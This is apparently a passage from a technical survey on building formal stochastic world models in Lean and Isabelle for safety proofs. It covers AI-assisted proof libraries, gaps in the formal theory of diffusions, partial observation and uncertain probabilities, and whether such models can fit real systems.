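Graduate exercises therefore no longer distinguish the best systems, at least when people supply a correct statement and Mathlib contains the theory. Tasks without those advantages are harder. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) gives AI agents 341 tasks from advanced mathematical sources. The agents receive an audited Lean statement and a proof in ordinary language, but must build the missing definitions and lemmas themselves. Success depended more on the agents' ability to build this missing theory than on the field of mathematics.

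Yang's *Formal-AVS* describes a benchmark closer to safety monitoring, with 60 theorems about confidence sequences, which are guarantees that hold at all times. The best general-purpose model proved 22 of them in a single attempt. A single attempt is a stricter test than the 40 turns FormalProofBench allows, so the result does not show that confidence sequences are unusually difficult.

### Proofs written with AI systems

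AI systems now write much of the new material. Coelho used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, throughout the library's development. Language models wrote both the statement and the proof for four of the benchmark entries, which Coelho then reviewed and refined by hand.

Isabelle's refereed archive also accepts such work. On 26 November 2026 it published *Brownian Motion* (Foster and Pardillo-Laursen, 2026), which includes a note that generative AI produced proofs and lemmas. The entry completes the construction of Brownian motion in Isabelle that was unfinished in 2025 and extends it to any finite number of dimensions.

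The kernel applies the same rules to a proof whoever wrote it. An extreme test was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. Its 17 million lines of Lean are far too many for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof a day later.

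Several independent checkers were run on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Lean has had bugs, but kernels written by different programmers are unlikely to share the same bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

The statement was easy to certify because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib defines it. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments, but that this does not affect whether the theorem is true.

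A safety theorem has no such ready-made statement. Its statement would have to define the AI system, its environment and the harm to avoid, and most of these definitions would be new. If an AI system writes them, reviewers have to check them line by line, even if they never read the proof.

In Shum's project, a reviewer identifies each hypothesis and conclusion in the textbook, finds its counterpart in Lean, and inspects any helper lemmas that affect the meaning. If the textbook passage, the Lean statement or a relevant definition later changes, the project discards the approval and repeats the review.

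The comparison can also reveal errors in the source. In Shum's textbook, one theorem about integrals omitted a condition that the surrounding text assumed. The AI agent found the omission and produced a counterexample to the theorem as printed.

Language models can do some of the reviewing. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) describes a procedure for research problems in theoretical computer science. One model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language without access to the original problem, and two others check whether the translation matches the problem and whether the statement is vacuous or trivial. Only 221 of the 398 problems ended up with a statement that passed. This filter is useful, but different models can make the same mistake, so approval by both is weaker evidence than a kernel check.

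### Package or Mathlib?

With AI assistance, packages can grow quickly. Coelho's benchmark grew from 330 to 804 entries between two versions of the paper, and the code roughly tripled. *Statopia* (Yao, 2026) describes Statlib, a statistics library that expands as an AI prover works on new results, with a review of each update. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that the company AxiomMath used AI agents to turn about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into 16 million lines of Lean.

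Such packages let people use a theorem now. Contributions to Mathlib can wait for months, as some from Degenne's group did, and reviewers often ask for a more general version or a different definition. A correct theorem about one-dimensional Brownian motion is more useful to a safety team with a deadline than a plan to cover all semimartingales.

Fast development leads to duplication. Before the November 2026 release, Coelho removed about sixty parallel developments from the library, including five definitions of the sums that approximate an Itô integral. Several independent libraries will probably accumulate even more versions of a concept, and a theorem about one version does not apply to another until someone proves that they agree. Mathlib's policy of one definition per concept prevents much of this duplication. Karina Hong, AxiomMath's chief executive, similarly says that AI agents need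 a library without bad early design decisions built into it.

These arguments apply to different parts of a library. The kernel can check a long, ugly proof in a package as reliably as a short one in Mathlib, so there is little reason to delay using the long proof. Definitions benefit more from slow review, because the kernel cannot check whether they are the right ones and every later statement depends on them. The certification of the Riemann hypothesis followed this division, with the 17 million lines in a separate package and the definition in Mathlib. For random processes, the definitions that most need to move into Mathlib are those of Brownian motion, the stochastic integral and solutions of stochastic differential equations.

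## What would a stochastic world model for a safety proof still lack?

Existing libraries can express almost everything in a safety theorem about a discrete-time system whose state the controller can see. They have much less for systems that run in continuous time, systems with imperfect sensors, and systems whose transition probabilities are not known exactly.

### One safety statement

Let I be a set of initial states, S a safe region, Π a set of permitted policies, N a number of steps and ε a small probability. A typical safety statement is

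for every x in I and every π in Π, P(Xₙ is outside S for some n < N) ≤ ε,

where P is the law of the path that starts at x while π controls the system.

| Object | Source |
|---|---|
| State space, I and S | Mathlib has measurable spaces and sets; the developer chooses these ones |
| One policy π | A sequence of Markov kernels, from Mathlib or the package Lean Machine Learning |
| The permitted set Π | The developer |
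| The environment | A Markov kernel, for which the developer supplies the formula and the numbers |
| The law P | Mathlib's `traj` |
| The event of leaving S | A finite union of cylinders, which Mathlib can show to be measurable |
| The bound ε | A new proof, for example from a supermartingale certificate |

For the robot that has to stay near its planned path, Π could contain every controller that at least halves the robot's distance from the path at each step, including any neural network that does so.

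The developer's own choices can make the statement vacuously true. In the 2025 report on a competition between verification tools, Abate and colleagues describe a building model with four coordinates, and its state space restricts the last two to between 29 and 36. In the printed set of initial states, those coordinates lie between 8 and 10, which is probably a misprint. No initial state is therefore in the state space, so a theorem about states in both sets would be true of any building, and Lean would accept it.

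### What verification tools can model

The competition's benchmarks are a useful sample of the systems people try to verify. Twelve are established, and the 2025 report adds a water network and a traffic scenario.

| Type of model | Examples | Mathematics needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete time, continuous state | Anaesthesia, autonomous vehicle, package delivery | Kernels on ℝⁿ, trajectory measures, Gaussian vectors |
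| Discrete time, hybrid state | Building automation, patrol robot | The same, for pairs of a mode and a point in ℝⁿ |
| Continuous time with random jumps | Heated tank, water sewage | Differential equations, random jump times |
| Continuous time with Brownian noise | Geometric Brownian motion | Itô calculus |
| Continuous time with noise, jumps and modes | Lane change | All of the above in several dimensions, and restarts at random times |

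Eight of the twelve established benchmarks run in discrete time, so the safety statement for them needs no new probability theory. The difficulty is the size of the calculation. One building model has seven dimensions, and the goal is to keep a room within half a degree of 20 °C for six steps. The tool IntervalMDP.jl divided the states into about 4.9 million cells, but the lower bound it proved on the probability of success was below 10⁻¹⁰. Another tool, SySCoRe, first reduced the model to two dimensions and obtained about 0.97 from the best starting point.

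The results may not be based on the same model of the building. Abate and colleagues report confusion across implementations over which equations are correct, including whether the controller appears in them.

### Systems that switch and jump

The state of a *stochastic hybrid* system consists of a mode, such as "changing lanes", and a point in ℝⁿ. In the lane-change scenario, two self-driving cars head for the same gap from opposite sides. Each car has five coordinates, for its position, heading, sideways speed and rate of turn. Brownian motion and occasional random jolts disturb the position. One car can detect the other's indicator after a random delay, and turns back if a collision is less than ten seconds away. A collision is a mode, so the safety statement is a bound on the probability of entering it. In one setting where ordinary simulation recorded no collisions, a specialised simulation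 method estimated this probability at about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but neither method proves a bound.

Without Brownian noise, Mathlib's trajectory measures would be enough to construct such a process. Between jumps, the state follows a differential equation. Let φₛ(x) be its position s units of time after leaving x, and let λ be the rate of jumps, which may depend on the state. Then

P(no jump by time t) = exp(−∫ λ(φₛ(x)) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t.

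A kernel can draw the jump time from this distribution and then draw the state after the jump. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem gives the law of the whole sequence, as in Hölzl's construction of continuous-time Markov chains. Someone would also have to prove that the process almost surely makes only finitely many jumps in any finite time.

With Brownian noise, the path between jumps solves a stochastic differential equation, and restarting it after a jump at a random time uses the strong Markov property. Coelho's existence theorem would not cover the cars even if extended to five dimensions, because it requires Lipschitz coefficients. The equations multiply the sideways speed by the cosine of the heading, and this product can change arbitrarily fast when the speed is large. The jump-diffusion theorems in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* do not help either, because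 they assume a process with independent increments, which excludes a car that steers in response to its position.

The lane-change model also contains a mistake that a formal definition could hide. Its steering rule uses dy/dt, the rate of change of the car's sideways position y. Since y includes a Brownian term, it almost surely has no derivative at any time. The intended quantity is probably the drift of y. Mathlib defines the derivative as 0 where none exists, so a literal translation into Lean would compile but lose the part of the rule that damps the steering.

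### The gaps in November 2026

The table shows what each library had in November 2026. A dash means that no one seems to have published a relevant proof. The last column lists results that seem to have no formal proof in any of these libraries.

| Need | Mathlib | Lean packages | Isabelle | None found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial observation and filtering | Posterior after one observation | Comparison of two models with hidden states | — | Equivalence with a process on beliefs |
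| Controlled diffusions in several dimensions | Gaussian vectors | One-dimensional Itô processes, product rule | Brownian motion in ℝⁿ | General Itô formula and controlled equations in ℝⁿ |
| Jump and hybrid processes | Trajectory measures | Jump-diffusions, with the process assumed | Continuous-time Markov chains | Motion with noise between jumps |
| Strong Markov property | — | A version that assumes its conclusion | Discrete-time processes | Brownian motion and diffusions |
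| Sets of probability measures | — | Worst-case expectations on finite spaces | Largest and smallest expectations over schedulers | Policies that are optimal against an uncertain model |
| Error of a simulated stochastic equation | — | Convergence of one option price, without a rate | — | Error bounds for whole paths |
| Bounds on parameters from data | Hoeffding, Azuma–Hoeffding | Uniform bounds for independent data | Bernstein, Bennett, McDiarmid | Bounds from one path of a controlled system |

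The gap in the row on simulation matters because a simulation checks a path only at certain times. Checking only at time 1, for example, would miss half of the Brownian paths that reach 2 by then. An error bound has to cover what happens between checks as well as the error in the simulated values. Discrete-time benchmarks can have a similar problem. The water network's equation for the volume of water in its tower is exact only if every flow stays constant during each sampling interval.

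Work on the last row has begun. System identification fits models of dynamical systems to measurements. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) formalize a standard lemma from this field on recovering the noise from a filtered signal. The textbook wording suggests that the lemma holds for every realisation of the noise, but they had to weaken this to almost every realisation in Lean. The lemma is a step towards bounding the error in a fitted parameter, but does not provide a bound.

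### Partial observation

Suppose a bridge is icy with probability 0.1, and a robot crossing it on ice crashes with probability 0.5. A sensor reports "clear" with probability 0.1 if the bridge is icy and 0.8 if it is not. If the robot crosses only after a "clear" report, it crashes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005.

In a *partially observed decision process*, a kernel G gives the distribution of the next observation for each action and new state. The policy may use only past observations and actions. Mathlib can already express this with a path that contains both states and observations, and policy kernels that do not depend on the states.

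A proof has to relate the sensor's reports to the ice, because the useful restriction on policies, "cross only after a clear report", is about the sensor. A bound proved for all policies that see the full state would avoid the sensor and also cover policies that see less. But this bound would be weak, because a policy that sees the full state can cross whenever there is ice.

The standard way to do this uses the *belief*, the conditional distribution of the hidden state given the observations and actions so far. Let b be the current belief, a the action, and K(x, a) the distribution of the next state from x. The update has two steps:

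1. *Predict.* Before the next observation, the probability that the next state lies in B is q(B) = ∫ K(x, a)(B) db(x).
2. *Correct.* If g(y | x′, a) is the density of observation y in state x′, the new belief after seeing y is

 b′(B) = ∫_B g(y | x′, a) dq(x′) / ∫ g(y | x′, a) dq(x′).

The bridge's condition doesn't change, so only the second step matters. A "clear" report lowers the probability of ice from 0.1 to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.72), or about 0.014. A second "clear" report lowers it to about 0.0017 if the sensor's errors are independent. If the robot waits for two such reports, it crashes with probability 0.0005. But if dirt on the lens caused the first error, it will probably cause the second too, and the risk could remain close to 0.005.

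The missing theorem would turn the hidden-state problem into an ordinary decision process whose state is the belief. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version on paper. For every policy that uses the whole history of observations and actions, some policy that uses only the time and the current belief has the same expected discounted reward. The safety statement needs the version for a fixed number of steps without discounting, which *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) describes as well established. That version applies if the model has a permanent failure state and a penalty of 1 when the system first enters it. The expected total penalty is then the probability of failure, and a barrier certificate can be a function of the belief.

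Mathlib is closer to this theorem than the table might suggest. The belief update can be obtained by disintegrating the kernel that takes a belief and an action to the joint law of the next observation and the next state. This gives a distribution over states for each belief, action and observation. Mathlib's disintegration theorem ensures that this distribution depends measurably on all three, if the state space is standard Borel and the σ-algebra on observations is countably generated. Someone would still have to prove, by induction, that repeated updates give the correct conditional distributions, and then that policies based on beliefs are as good as any others.

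Using the theorem would be harder, because the verified planning programs in Isabelle need a finite list of states, and even with two hidden states the belief can be any number between 0 and 1.

### Sets of probability measures

The certificate for the robot near its path assumed Gaussian noise with variance 1. A developer who has measured the noise might know only that its variance is at most 1.1. The model can express this by replacing the single distribution K(x, a) with a set 𝒫(x, a) of possible distributions. The safety bound must then hold whichever distribution is correct.

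A probability known only to lie within a range can be interpreted as fixed or as free to change at each step. Suppose that rain has an unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and that a failure requires rain on the first day and none on the second. If p is the same on both days, the risk is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If p may change overnight, the risk can reach 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Letting p change is safe but more pessimistic, and it is easier to use in proofs because it treats each step separately.

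Under that interpretation, the only change to a barrier certificate is that the expected next value of V must be at most V(x) + c at every safe state x, for every permitted action a and every distribution in 𝒫(x, a). The usual bound on the probability of failure then holds however the environment picks distributions from the sets. If its choices depend measurably on the history, they form a sequence of kernels to which the ordinary barrier argument applies.

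For the robot, V(x) = exp(x²/4) still works. With variance 1.1, the expected next value is at most 1.491 · V^0.556, so V rises by at most 0.491 on average instead of 0.415. A smaller variance gives a smaller expected next value. The bound for 1,000 steps increases only from about 6 × 10⁻⁹ to 7 × 10⁻⁹, and it covers every variance up to 1.1, even if the variance changes from step to step.

Calculating the exact worst case requires more theory, because the supremum of uncountably many measurable functions need not be measurable, so the next step of the calculation might be undefined. A *measurable selection theorem* gives conditions under which one can choose a nearly worst distribution as a measurable function of the state. Such a theorem seems difficult to obtain in Lean at present. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* has to assume the result of a measurable selection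 in its general theorem on markets without arbitrage.

Sets of measures are useful even when the original model is exact. IntervalMDP.jl and another competitor, IMPaCT, replace a continuous state space with a grid of cells. For the robot with noise of variance 1, the probability that the next position is above 2 is about 0.023 from position 0 and 0.067 from position 1. A cell that contains both positions has no single transition probability, so the tools store an interval that contains the probabilities from all of its points.

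For a finite grid, Hölzl's Isabelle library can already express much of this, because its decision processes give each state a set of permitted distributions. Intervals allow infinitely many distributions, but these form a polytope with finitely many corners, and an expectation always reaches its maximum at a corner. If Π allows any choice from a finite list of actions, the corners for all the actions can go into one set. A single scheduler can then make the choices of both the policy and the environment, because the safety statement must hold for the worst choices of both.

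When designing a policy, the developer instead wants the one that does best against the worst environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) surveys this problem, which no one seems to have formalized. The *interval iteration* in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching a goal and stops when they are close. It takes the transition probabilities as known, so it does not solve the robust problem.

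### Does the model fit the world?

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, expect larger libraries and AI provers to close these gaps. Recent progress supports this expectation. The previous version of Coelho's library assumed the conclusion of Lévy's characterisation of Brownian motion, and the November 2026 version proves it. Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, wrote the Lean proofs for three sections of *Iterated Graph Systems (I)* (2026), a paper on random walks. *Lean Pool* (2026) presents an archive of formal mathematics that AI systems maintain.

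Some of this progress relies on results that are assumed without proof. The proofs in *Iterated Graph Systems (I)* take several published theorems as hypotheses, including the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality and a theorem on the convergence of processes, although Mathlib has a version of Azuma–Hoeffding. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports Lean proofs of five results about learned world models with no `sorry`, but adds missing mathematics as axioms, including a form of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. More library work would fix both problems, so they are not objections to the advocates' plan.

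Critics also object that fitting the model to the world is harder than proving theorems about it. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) illustrates one reason with a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. In one model of the route, delays persist into the next period, and in another they do not. The planner never uses the route at the only time when the models disagree, so both give every possible record the same probability, and no amount of data changes the odds between them.

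Murjani and Patel checked this theorem in Lean, along with an example in which the data-gathering policy visits every hidden state but yields no evidence about which of two models is correct. A proof that a new policy is safe could therefore depend entirely on which model is assumed, even though both fit the old data equally well.

Advocates can reply with an algorithm from the same paper. It takes two finite models and a policy, and either proves that the policy's data can never separate the models or finds an experiment that would. For the planner, such an experiment could be sending one shipment straight after a late delivery. In three of four test environments, the data could not separate the models, and the suggested experiment separated them each time. However, the algorithm compares only models that someone has already written down, and for a safety question the experiment needed may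 be dangerous, such as driving on the ice.

Advocates can also replace a single model with a set of measures wide enough to contain the true one, but it is difficult to show that the set is wide enough. The water network's consumption model uses 8,448 readings from a water company with 3,700 consumers, taken every 15 minutes for 88 days. If none of the readings includes a burst main and, generously, they are independent, then with 99% confidence the probability of a burst in any 15 minutes is at most about 0.00055. This still allows a chance as high as 42% of at least one burst in the next 1,000 intervals, or about ten days. To bring that chance below 0.001 with the same confidence, the company would need about 4.6 million readings without a burst, or 131 years of data.

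The advocates' best answer is that not all knowledge comes from data. The equation for the volume of water in the tower follows from conservation of mass, so nobody needs 131 years of readings to trust it. But the equation is correct only if it includes every flow, and the model omits the flow from a burst main.

If the competition's tools shared one Lean definition of the seven-coordinate building, it would be clear which equations they analysed, but it could still be uncertain whether those equations describe the building.

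The critics seem to be right for most physical and social systems. Several mathematical gaps have closed within months, but no proof can rule out an event that the model omits, and nobody has a complete description of, for example, the people a delivery robot will meet. The objection is much weaker for software such as a firewall, whose rules can be read in full, because the code itself supplies most of the model.
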